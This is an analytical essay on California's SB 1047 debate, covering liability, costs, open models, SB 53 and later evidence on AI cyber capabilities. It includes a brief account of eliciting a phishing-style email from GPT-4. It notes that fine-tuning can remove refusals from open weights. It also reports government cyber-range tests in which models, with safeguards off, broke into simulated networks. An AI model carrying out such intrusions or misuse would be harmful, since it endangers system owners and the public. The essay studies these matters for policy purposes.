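Greenhut wanted regulation to focus on demonstrable harms, yet he gave lawmakers credit for limiting lawsuits, one of the main ways the law responds to such harms. In June, Rinehart recommended relying on existing law, but in September he objected to "reasonable care", the standard negligence law already uses. R Street called the combination of targeted regulation and tort liability "the superior way to address AI concerns" but opposed a bill that contained a good deal of liability.

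AEI's piece suggests a consistent version of their position, in which liability is fine when it applies equally to every tool, but special rules for AI make companies afraid to use it. AEI was writing about laws on automated decisions, but the same reasoning could apply to SB 1047, which singled out large models and tied its fines to their computing costs. This would be a good answer if general law dealt adequately with harms from software, but Dean Ball doubted that it did. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he described an implicit "liability wall" around software, because most tort law concerns physical harm and lawyers struggle to say what careful software development requires. He feared that removing this wall could halt the industry's dynamism. If Ball was right about the wall, existing law offered less protection than R Street implied, and if he was right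 about the danger, liability is a heavier alternative to regulation than its supporters imagine.

By 2026 some writers on the right wanted developers to face more liability. In *The Hammurabi solution to AI*, a Washington Examiner column of 14 September, Carroll (2026) offered strict liability as a model for AI, under which companies and individuals would be accountable for the harms their systems cause. The title refers to the Babylonian code, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly made house collapsed and killed its owner. Carroll's proposal fits the doctrine of acting after harm, but it is harsher on fault than SB 1047, which would have given a careful developer a defense.

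Others on the right had already proposed this idea. After ChatGPT generated a false accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley, Mind Matters (2023), a site run by the conservative Discovery Institute, suggested strict liability as an alternative to new regulation. *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (Bolt, 2026) proposed a version based on existing tort law three days before Carroll's column appeared.

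Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, including claims of wrongful death and public nuisance. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law already provide much of what is needed. But the law professor Ryan Calo thought courts were generally unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, so Carroll's rule would probably need a new statute.

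## The supporters' case for SB 1047

The people who urged Newsom to sign SB 1047 did not agree about how dangerous AI was. Geoffrey Hinton had warned of human extinction, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also worried about bias and disinformation. But they could share an argument with four premises:

1. A disaster of the kind the bill described would do enormous damage.
2. The chance that a future model will help cause one is too high to ignore.
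3. Companies spend too little on preventing harm to other people, because they bear only a small part of the cost.
4. The bill's duties were cheap to carry out.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) made all four points in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They wrote that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to make testing necessary, that companies had "massive incentives" to skimp on precautions, and that the bill was "remarkably light-touch". They put no number on the probability. Even if all four premises are true, the bill was worth passing only if its duties would have lowered the risk, and James Broughel doubted that they would.

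### What the companies had already promised

Scott Wiener usually defended SB 1047 by saying that it required nothing new. In his office's press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, he said that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". Leading developers had made these commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. A company that has promised to test its models can't easily call a law requiring those tests unworkable.

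Wiener overstated his case in a podcast interview, Frazier, Wiener and Patja (2024), *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*, when he said that the bill did "nothing more" than hold the labs to their word. The bill also allowed fines of up to 30 percent of a company's computing costs and court orders halting a release, and no company had volunteered for either.

In the spring before the veto, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that every big company except Meta already did roughly the testing the bill required. Senator Scott Wiener argued in his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that a law was still needed because voluntary commitments "are not enforceable". By that reasoning, the law would have mattered most for a company that had never started testing, or one tempted to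 stop because a rival was about to release something better.

In *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) called SB 1047 a "light touch and measured first step" and said legal duties would put competitors on an equal footing. He was replying in Fortune to Fei-Fei Li, and the magazine disclosed that Wiener's office had helped arrange the article. Bengio praised the bill for relying on companies' own assessments of risk, but shortly afterwards wrote that society cannot let corporations "grade their own homework". The bill's annual audits only partly resolve this contradiction, since the company would still have chosen its own tests.

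Wiener also defended the premise about probability. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, had complained that the bill dealt with hypothetical existential risks. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that its focus was engineered pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks, not "Terminator" risks. He noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a potential threat from their models, and cited the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon.

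The bill's backers acknowledged that these were forecasts. Their guide, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the capabilities in question as ones "that models currently do not possess" but might gain within a couple of years. So supporters and columnists disagreed mainly about the next models rather than those of 2024.

### A plan that outsiders could read

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described it as essentially a transparency bill, which mostly required a developer to write a safety plan, publish it and follow it. He argued that this would lower the risk because, once the plan and its test results were public, other people could find flaws in it and press the company to fix them. Injunctions and lawsuits were a backstop in case that pressure failed.

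He joked that Meta could meet the bill's definition of a protocol by submitting a document that said the company laughed at safety. But other clauses required the protocol to set out real tests and safeguards, so such a document would not have complied with the bill.

Some critics said the bill was pointless because negligence law already made careless developers liable. Mowshowitz replied that, if so, the bill could hardly threaten the industry, since anything a company wanted to do was either already illegal or would stay legal. His reply answers critics who called the liability rules both redundant and ruinous, but not those who thought the liability rules redundant and the new audits and paperwork a burden.

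How much would they have cost? Alexander guessed that safety testing would add less than 1 percent to the cost of training a model as powerful as GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. For the audits, Mowshowitz relied on a prediction market, which he admitted was very lightly traded. It gave an 81 percent chance that a company could buy an audit for less than $500,000. For a model at the bill's cost threshold, that is at most

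$500,000 / $100 million = 0.5 percent

of the training cost each year. He thought the total was very unlikely to exceed 1 percent, which at that price allows for two annual audits. Alexander offered to bet that no big AI company would leave California over the bill and that none would report spending a large share of its budget on compliance. The veto meant that nobody could settle the bets.

These estimates leave out the largest possible cost, the value of a model that a developer decides not to release. Mowshowitz accepted that the bill could slow AI substantially in that case, but only if releasing the model would have been negligent, and he was content with that.

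Both bloggers admitted that the early text had flaws. Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* (May 2024) pointed out two. The first was that someone could train a derivative model without limit and leave the original developer responsible. He proposed moving responsibility to the new developer once further training used a quarter of the original computing power, or 10^26 operations if that was lower. For a model at the threshold, a quarter is 2.5 × 10^25 operations, close to the 3 × 10^25 in the final text. The second flaw was that the bill judged a model's danger by comparing its user with a person who had no access to any covered model. As such models became common, he wrote, almost every complex task would become easier with one, so the comparison would make each new model look dangerous. This flaw seems to have survived, since the final exclusion for publicly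 available information did not count information from other covered models.

Mowshowitz also listed what he considered good reasons to oppose the bill. A person might not believe in catastrophic harms, might reject nearly all regulation on principle, or might think that negligent companies should go ahead because the benefits are worth it. Greenhut fits the first case. Rinehart came close to the third when he wrote that lower mortality could justify large existential risks, but his main complaint was that the statute was badly made. Mowshowitz thought some complaints of that kind were legitimate but didn't justify opposing the bill.

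### Why companies would do too little

The premise about underinvestment describes a standard market failure. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders a negative externality, and the usual example is a factory that pollutes a river. The owner compares the price of a filter with the factory's own losses, not with the losses of everyone downstream, so even an owner who is neither greedy nor careless buys too little filtering.

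The invented company described earlier is worth $10 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of enabling a $1 trillion disaster. Suppose every $10 million a year it spends on precautions halves that chance. The first $10 million cuts society's expected loss from $1 billion to $500 million, the next to $250 million, and so on. Six steps are worth taking, because a seventh would save less than it costs. A company that expects to bear only part of the loss will stop sooner.

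| Share of the loss the company bears | Spending that pays for the company | Yearly chance of disaster that remains |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | $60 million | 1 in 64,000 |
| 10 percent | $30 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1 percent | Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |

The $10 billion company is in the bottom row because it can't lose more than it has. Competition also discourages spending on safety, since a company that spends more than its rivals may fall behind them. Customers may avoid a company they don't trust, which gives it some reason to spend on safety, but few of the victims of an engineered pandemic would be customers.

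None of the free-market columnists seems to have answered this premise directly. Dean Ball came closest to engaging with the whole argument. In Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, he granted that if the feared dangers were real, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". But he denied that we live in such a world and wanted policy to "react to known facts". He was objecting to the claim about probability and did not address the economics.

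Tort liability, which R Street preferred, would correct companies' underinvestment in safety only where a company could afford to pay for the damage. Mangu-Ward's fear of regulatory capture is a reason to think that government would do badly too. To use it against SB 1047, she would have had to show that a duty to publish and follow a safety plan was worse than the underinvestment.

The columnists could have made the better reply that companies don't collect all the benefits of their inventions either. If an AI model helps to find a drug, much of the gain goes to patients. A market might therefore produce too little AI as well as too little safety, and a rule that slowed AI would make the first problem worse. Rinehart and Bailey both wrote about lives that AI might save, but neither made this argument about incentives. It would still be a better argument for subsidizing research than for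 leaving precautions to the companies.

### The slippery slope

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had just finished two years on leave at OpenAI, supported the bill although his former employer opposed it. *In Support of SB 1047* gives the only explanation he could find for many tech leaders' opposition, which is that they thought the bill's contents hardly mattered. In their view, once lawmakers accepted that worries about AI catastrophe were legitimate, the worriers would keep asking for more until they had killed the industry. Aaronson replied that this argument would rule out any regulation of AI, so people who use it must either reject the idea that humanlike AI is risky or oppose government intervention even with the planet at stake.

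One of Aaronson's readers, Ilay, objected that the slippery slope began with regulating a technology before it had done significant harm, and compared this to regulating the first car makers before anyone had died in a crash. Aaronson answered that people who find the idea of serious harm ridiculous should not mind a liability law, since it would cost them almost nothing unless the harm occurred.

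Another reader, Neil, pointed out that judging companies by their competitors' habits would lead them to copy one another. Companies would have to write their plans in advance, and their best defense in court would be that they had done what everyone else did. If the shared plan had a flaw, every company would have the same one. This is a real drawback, but not a decisive one, because publishing the plans could also help outsiders find the flaw before a disaster.

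Whether the slope exists is partly a question of fact. California's next law, SB 53, was lighter than SB 1047, which is evidence against the slope, although the veto had changed the politics by then. As evidence for the slope, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, reports that in 2026 Wiener and two other state legislators asked the leading companies to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. This went well beyond publishing plans. But the legislators were asking for an agreement among companies, not a statute, and they were responding to new incidents.

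Aaronson wrote that, for someone who expects AI to quickly advance beyond human control, SB 1047 was "a piece of tissue paper in the path of an approaching tank". He thought the bill would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond step by step.

### Money, and the other opinion page

In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig (2024) rejected the complaint that SB 1047 ignored present harms such as deepfakes. He compared this objection to voting down a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. According to the article's subtitle, "powerful tech interests" were trying to kill the bill while claiming to support AI safety.

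Other supporters added detail to the charge about money. Wiener told Frazier that the tech industry had prevented Congress from acting. If so, leaving AI to Washington would mean having no law. Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* pointed out that many of the eight House Democrats who asked for a veto had taken a lot of money from tech. After the veto, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten about Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Alexander's sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and he admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway opposed it.

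Neither donations nor Greenhut's job at R Street shows that an argument was wrong. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, which counts against the popular theory that the biggest developers wanted to use it against smaller rivals. Some people inside the industry supported it. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported a statement from employees who called it "feasible and appropriate" for their companies to test for severe harms. The signers included the head of legal at Elon Musk's xAI.

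The Los Angeles Times editorial board started from much the same facts as Greenhut but reached the opposite conclusion. Greenhut thought legislators could not understand the technology, while the board stressed that its own makers had asked for rules, citing the 2023 letter in which more than 1,000 researchers and industry leaders sought a six-month pause. The board's main precedent was social media, which lawmakers had waited to regulate and were still trying to catch up with. It also noted that tech leaders often welcomed regulation in public and then fought particular bills. The board gave no more of an estimate of the danger than Greenhut did, relying instead on the experts' alarm. But it did address the complaint about present harms, writing that good bills on immediate misuse did not remove the need to prevent future disasters.

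Wiener made the same point to people who wanted to regulate uses of AI instead of models. He favored regulating both, and said some of these people were also fighting the bills to regulate uses. Alexander answered them by asking whether California should regulate al-Qaeda if Meta released a model and al-Qaeda retrained it for terrorism.

### Supporters who wanted more

The August amendments dismayed some of the bill's supporters. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the state could now use the bill only after something terrible had happened, and that rich companies might "make mincemeat" of the reasonable care standard. He overlooked the attorney general's power to seek an injunction beforehand, which Mowshowitz had noticed. Marcus also found the bill too narrow because it did little about defamation, invasion of privacy or lost jobs.

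He still wanted SB 1047 to pass. It would protect whistleblowers and remind developers that negligence law applied to them, since the law can't deter people who don't know about it. He also feared that a defeat would convince everyone that big tech companies always win, and that nobody would bother to try again.

Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI went further on liability, arguing that AI labs should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the attorney general could prove that their safety plan was inadequate. Otherwise, a company might focus on having a defensible plan rather than on making the system safe.

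In *California's AI safety bill is under fire*, Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar and Hoover Institution fellow, made a tactical case for signing the bill. He called the industry's objections "not frivolous" and expected the bill to need further amendment. But he thought a veto would leave opponents with little reason to negotiate, because having no law suited them. If Newsom signed, the same companies would have to help repair a law they disliked. As evidence that AI companies would not restrain themselves, Lin cited OpenAI, whose board fired its chief executive in November 2023 and was overruled within days, even though the company had given the board that power to protect the public interest.

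About half of this proved correct. Opponents did return to negotiations, but SB 53 was weaker than SB 1047, as one would expect if the veto had strengthened their bargaining position. According to Alexander, some supporters warned after the veto that the industry would get a much worse deal next time, but that prediction was less accurate.

### What the polls asked

Supporters often said the public backed the bill, and opponents answered that the polls were loaded. Groups sympathetic to the bill had commissioned or run the surveys, and the figures depended on the question. The Guardian reported that at least 80 percent of California voters backed the bill's core provisions in an August poll, which asked about making developers liable for a catastrophe if they had not taken appropriate safety measures. After the veto, the sponsors claimed the support of 77 percent of voters, in a release quoted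 in *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist*.

Opponents ran their own poll, whose question Alexander parodied as asking whether people supported a horrible bill that would devastate innovation by creating a giant bureaucracy. In September a pollster friendly to the bill worked with an opponent on a version that included arguments against it, and Californians favored SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25. This is the most useful figure because both sides worked on the wording. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill before being polled, so even this result reflects their opinion of a short summary.

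## Would SB 1047 have burdened start-ups and open models?

The columnists' most concrete predictions about SB 1047 were that it would end open-source AI, leave the field to the largest companies, burden start-ups most and push developers out of California. How well-founded each prediction was depends on when the columnist made it, because lawmakers rewrote the relevant clauses between February and August 2024.

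### The claim that it would outlaw open models

Dean Ball made the boldest prediction, writing in Hyperdimensional the week Wiener introduced the bill that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models", possibly across the whole country. He based this on the bill's performance clause, which could cover even a cheap model if it performed well enough. Open-source developers compete on efficiency, and small open models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Ball expected cheap models to keep catching up, which would bring them under the bill.

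Ball also argued that no developer could guarantee that an open model would not be misused. As an example, he wrote to GPT-4 as a hacker with poor English might, asking for an email in which the IT director of a wastewater plant tells employees to reset their passwords. GPT-4 complied, and nothing in the request showed that the email was for phishing. Ball asked how anyone could rule out misuse of an open model, whose safety features a user can disable, when a closed and heavily tested one was this easy to misuse.

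The example shows that misuse is hard to rule out, but writing a phishing email falls well short of a hazardous capability. Under the California Legislature's February text, a model had such a capability only if it made a disaster significantly easier to cause, and criminals wrote convincing emails long before GPT-4.

Ball also left out the instruction to "implement reasonable safeguards and requirements", which introduces the bill's list of what a developer must do before releasing a model that has no safety determination. He quoted items from the list, such as "prevent an individual" from using the model to cause a critical harm, and concluded that open release would be impossible. With the omitted words, the developer has to take reasonable steps to prevent such use, which is a much lighter duty than preventing it.

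Even so, he had found a real difficulty. The February text counted a capability as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. A developer can block dangerous requests to a closed model, but anyone who downloads an open model's weights can train the block away. A model that was safe only because it refused dangerous requests would therefore probably have had to stay closed. This restriction was much narrower than a ban on open models, because developers could still have published models that stayed harmless after such tampering.

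Mowshowitz, in *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, replied that the bill did not ban any existing open model. He thought the performance clause could cover at most three current models, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Claude, all closed. Anything built on someone else's model was a derivative and "fine by default". If an open model did catch up, he expected it to come from Meta or the French company Mistral, not a small start-up.

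In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball answered that Mistral was a start-up, less than a year old and almost certainly with fewer than 50 employees. He conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models", meaning the large models that other developers build on. But he argued that the freedom to modify such models is worth little if nobody can release them. He was concerned about future models, so a list of existing ones did not address his concern.

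Ball and Mowshowitz also disagreed about what a developer had to do before training, and each was partly right. As Ball said, the February text required a developer who could not make the safety determination to put safeguards in place before training. But such a developer could usually still train, as Mowshowitz said.

Mowshowitz had noticed a shortcut that Ball did not mention. A developer could make the safety determination for a new model by showing that it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a determination. A start-up slightly behind the leaders could therefore have relied on their determinations, but only if the leaders had been able to make them. Mowshowitz overstated the case when he wrote that any model behind the frontier qualified automatically.

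Ball's warning about prison was soon largely out of date. In his rebuttal, he wrote that a developer who was wrong about a model's safety risked four years in jail, though he doubted that an honest mistake could count as perjury. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, the bill's 20 March version protected developers who made a good-faith error, provided they reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they complied. In an April email to Marginal Revolution, Ball still described a duty to "guarantee" safety under penalty of perjury.

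### Who answered for a modified copy

The February version of the bill applied its main duties only to models that were not derivatives, and a derivative remained one however much further training it received. The original developer had to take reasonable steps against misuse of both its own model and versions made by others. In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out a loophole in the definition. Because an exact copy counted as a derivative, a company could train a model, copy it to other machines and treat the copy as exempt.

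Lawmakers then had to decide how much fine-tuning would make someone else responsible for a model. The text that reached the committee set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing power used to train the original model. The committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August the legislature added that the fine-tuning must also cost more than $10 million. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the $10 million floor would have made no difference until the price of computing fell by two-thirds.

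Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, before an amendment that month set a minimum cost for fine-tuning. The firm correctly complained that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, also described the July text as setting a limit on operations with no dollar figure. If computing fell to a tenth of its price, the limit of 3 × 10^25 operations would cost $3 million to reach, which many start-ups can afford. Andreessen Horowitz compared the threshold to export controls from the 1990s that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison fitted fine-tuning until the August amendment, but it never fitted newly trained models because the bill already had a $100 million cost test for them.

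The firm's larger claim, that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, was wrong. The firm reasoned that the definition of a derivative set no minimum amount of modification. But the duties fell on developers, and the committee had defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one past the threshold. A start-up that did less fine-tuning than that would not become a developer, and the company that trained the original model would be responsible for the start-up's derivative.

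Andreessen Horowitz had a better case on the kill switch. The June amendments required developers to be able to shut down "a covered model" and all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Read literally, the control condition applied only to the derivatives. Wiener had said that the duty covered only models the developer controlled, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had written that the open-source community could "rest easy". The bill's definitions partly supported this reading, because they counted a downloaded copy as a derivative. The Legislature settled the question in the final text by applying the condition to covered models too.

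Lawmakers limited the shutdown requirement because developers cannot switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. The California Chamber of Commerce had warned that a broader requirement would discourage companies from publishing weights. The committee responded by letting developers put the switch in the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of in the model. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz called the result a special exception for open models. He thought it might leave a serious security problem, since nobody could recall an open model in an emergency.

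### Start-ups and the largest companies

Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* predicted that the bill would restrict AI development to "only the largest companies capable of bearing these costs". Greenhut expected start-ups to suffer most. The column gave no figure for the costs and did not mention the size of the models covered.

Fixed costs weigh more on small companies. Suppose that tests, audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year for any model. That would add 40 percent to the cost of a $5 million model, 2 percent to a $100 million model and 0.2 percent to a $1 billion model. If SB 1047 had applied to all three, the columnists would have been right. But the bill's $100 million threshold exempted the companies that could least afford to comply, and left those just above it at a modest disadvantage to the largest companies.

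Andreessen Horowitz thought the bill's $100 million threshold gave start-ups little protection, because several that it had funded had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But a company may spend that money on salaries, failed experiments and several models, while the bill counted only the cost of the computing power used to train a single model. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for new models was 10^26, which none of the three had exceeded.

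The firm's more useful finding was that the computing power used to train AI models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a company with a model at half the bill's threshold would cross it with a new model about six months later. The bill would soon have applied to the leading developers, but a start-up would still have had to spend more than $100 million on one model to be covered.

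A few young companies do spend that much, and SB 1047 had no exemption for them. When Wiener introduced the bill, he said in a post that Mowshowitz quoted that its standards applied "only to the largest models, not startups". This was true of nearly all start-ups, but not of one that had raised a very large sum to compete with OpenAI. Ball wanted more companies of that kind, and a law that adds costs just as a challenger catches up does give incumbents some protection. However, Amazon, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, so they don't seem to have valued that protection much.

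### Three developers under the first and final texts

The table applies both texts to three invented developers, again assuming that 10^26 operations cost $100 million. The company adapting an open model appears twice, because the result depends on how much it spends.

| Developer | February 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up training a $5 million model | Exempt, unless the model performs about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 | Exempt |
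| Company spending $2 million to adapt a large open-weight model | No main duties, but the original developer must set reasonable requirements for it | No duties; the original developer answers for the adapted model |
| Company spending $40 million to adapt the same model | Same as above | Becomes the developer of a new covered model, with the full duties |
| Laboratory releasing a $200 million open-weight model | May release it after certifying that it has no hazardous capability, or with reasonable safeguards if no unreasonable risk remains | May release it after testing, with reasonable care and no unreasonable risk; yearly audits follow |

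The start-up's position under the February text would have worsened over time. The bill would have covered the start-up only once its model matched a $100 million model for a twentieth of the price. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by two-thirds a year, this would happen in a little under three years. Ball's worry about cheap models was therefore reasonable when he wrote, and the legislature later removed its cause.

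The company spending $40 million would have been worse off under the final text, which would have required it to have its own safety protocol, tests and auditor. Under the February text, it could have left most of the responsibility with the original developer. The change benefited original developers. Meta, for example, would no longer have been responsible for a rival's expensive retraining of its model. The drafting error in the definition of a derivative might have mattered for the company spending $2 million, but only in determining whether the original developer was responsible.

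The laboratory had the most to lose. If it broke the law and harm resulted or was imminent, it could have been fined up to $20 million, and up to $60 million for a later violation, in addition to any damages. Keeping the model for its own staff would not have exempted it, because the final version of the bill covered any use beyond training, testing and legal compliance. Foley & Lardner had found the July text unclear on this point.

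### Models that large companies might have withheld

Most start-ups don't train frontier models, so SB 1047 would have affected them mainly through the decisions of larger companies. Many build on open-weight models that they could not afford to train themselves. If Meta had stopped publishing such models, the loss would have mattered much more to these start-ups than Meta's compliance costs. University researchers would have been in the same position.

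Mowshowitz answers in the *Guide to SB 1047* that the bill would hold back only negligent releases, but this assumes that companies can tell which releases a court would call negligent. A cautious legal department might also block a model that was safe enough, because nobody had yet tested the standard in court.

Legal risk is more likely to make developers of open models too cautious. Unlike a company that sells access to a closed model, a company that gives away the weights earns little from them directly to offset that risk, and it can't fix faults in the copies after release. It might decide that even a small chance of a lawsuit isn't worth taking. Existing negligence law already creates some of this risk, so the effect of SB 1047 would have been only what it added, such as fines and a written record for plaintiffs to use.

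Andreessen Horowitz had some evidence that large companies withhold products over regulation. Meta had announced in July 2024 that it would not release a new version of Llama, its open-weight model, in the European Union, and Apple had said it might delay AI features there. These announcements make the columnists' fear plausible, but they are weak evidence about SB 1047 because companies in Europe face many other rules on technology, and Apple's dispute was over a law on the power of large platforms.

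The firm also pointed out that start-ups could lose a model they relied on if the attorney general obtained an order to shut it down. This was a real risk for a business built on one supplier's closed model. The final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but gave ordinary customers no similar protection. A start-up running its own copy of an open model would have been safer, because the developer was not required to be able to shut down that copy.

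### Leaving California

The prediction that companies would leave California assumes that leaving would have helped them. The bill would not have applied to start-ups below its thresholds, so they had no reason to leave because of it. Whether leaving would have helped a frontier developer depended on how far the law reached beyond the state. Ball noted in Hyperdimensional in February that the bill left this unclear.

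Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by moving. But California can often regulate what out-of-state companies sell to Californians. If courts had read the bill that way, a company that moved to Texas would also have had to give up its customers in California, the most populous state. In the *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz made a similar point about start-ups that depend on open models. If Meta withheld a model, start-ups outside California would lose it too, because no model is "open in Texas and closed in California".

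As evidence of the threat, the firm noted that California had ranked only ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had lost technology jobs, and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. All of this happened before SB 1047 existed, so it shows that companies were leaving California for other reasons. The bill might have persuaded a few more to leave, but the firm did not estimate how many.

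### What compliance would have cost

The few figures SB 1047's supporters gave, such as the 1 percent ceiling on audit costs in the *Guide to SB 1047*, were guesses, and none relied on a survey of developers or an auditor's quote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied that the bill would create "exorbitant costs" for start-ups, relying largely on the $100 million threshold.

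Will Rinehart (2025) later tried to measure the cost of AI laws more systematically. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* used four large language models to estimate what AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, would cost each business. The estimates ranged from $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The method is quick and lets a reader compare several estimates, but the models could share the same mistaken assumptions about how long the work takes, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that the estimates are accurate.

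AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* discusses checking such estimates from language models against an official one, which California commissioned from economists when it changed its privacy rules. A close match would justify some confidence in the method for similar rules, but less for SB 1047, because testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon is far less routine than the privacy assessments many consultants already do.

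AB 1018 would have applied to ordinary businesses that use software to make important decisions, so estimates of its cost can't be applied directly to SB 1047, which would have covered only a handful of laboratories. They do give a sense of scale, with Rinehart's range topping out at $600,000 a year. If SB 1047 had cost ten times as much, the annual expense would have been 6 percent of the training cost of the cheapest model it covered. That would have been a serious expense, but it probably would not have determined by itself who could build a frontier model.

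### What SB 53 can test

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, so some of these predictions can now be partly tested. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* notes that SB 1047 would similarly have required developers to implement a safety protocol and report incidents. What companies spend on these duties under SB 53 is a fair guide to what they would have spent under SB 1047. Spending under SB 53 excludes the yearly audits and shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required, and includes regular risk summaries for the state's emergency services office, which SB 1047 did not require.

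Developers' response to the law could support the claim about relocation but not refute it. If a light law drives developers out of California, a heavier one would probably have driven out more. If they stay, that shows only that having to publish a safety framework is not enough to make them move. Researchers would also have to separate the law's effect from those of taxes, housing costs and the supply of engineers, and eleven months is a short time to move a laboratory.

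The effects of SB 53 are even weaker evidence of what SB 1047 would have done to open models. SB 1047 would have banned developers from releasing dangerous models, and that ban was the part of the bill most likely to keep weights private. SB 53 has no such ban, so Ball's prediction about SB 1047 could still be right even if large American companies keep releasing new open models. If they release far fewer, it would be hard to blame SB 53, because a company might close its models simply to earn more from them.

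The start-ups that SB 1047 might have burdened are those with little revenue and a model costing more than $100 million. SB 53 exempts such companies from its main duties because their revenue is low, so their experience under it will provide little evidence of how they would have coped with SB 1047's audits and liability.

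## What evidence since 2024 says about the harms called hypothetical

In August 2024, when eight groups told Newsom that the harms in SB 1047 had no real-world examples, neither side had much evidence about what the next models could do. By the end of 2026, researchers had let models attack simulated company networks and run a trial in which novices tried to make a virus with a chatbot's help. AI companies had also disclosed that their models broke into real computer systems during testing.

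These findings count against different claims. A test in which a model does something shows that it is possible, but not how often people will use a model that way. A real incident is better evidence of likelihood, even if it causes no serious harm. Someone who wants to see a catastrophe before legislating could accept all of this evidence and still think it too early to legislate.

### Cyberattacks

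The best evidence on cyberattacks comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without hurting anyone.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a small, weakly defended company. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the range's 32 steps. A skeptic could fairly reply that ordinary criminals also break into weak networks, and AISI acknowledged that it had not yet tested the model on hardened and defended networks.

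AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no planted weakness for the model to find. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken in on every completed run. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models began with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI gave them only an objective, which was to obtain the scrambled password of the administrator of the research department's computers. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

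| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Could luck explain twelve successes in a row? If a model's true success rate is q, the chance of twelve straight successes is q^12, which falls to 5 percent at

q = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

A true rate much below 78 percent is therefore unlikely, at least on this network and under these conditions.

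The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and although it ran automatic protection software, no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. One Windows defense was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But AISI thought better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all have improved the models' results.

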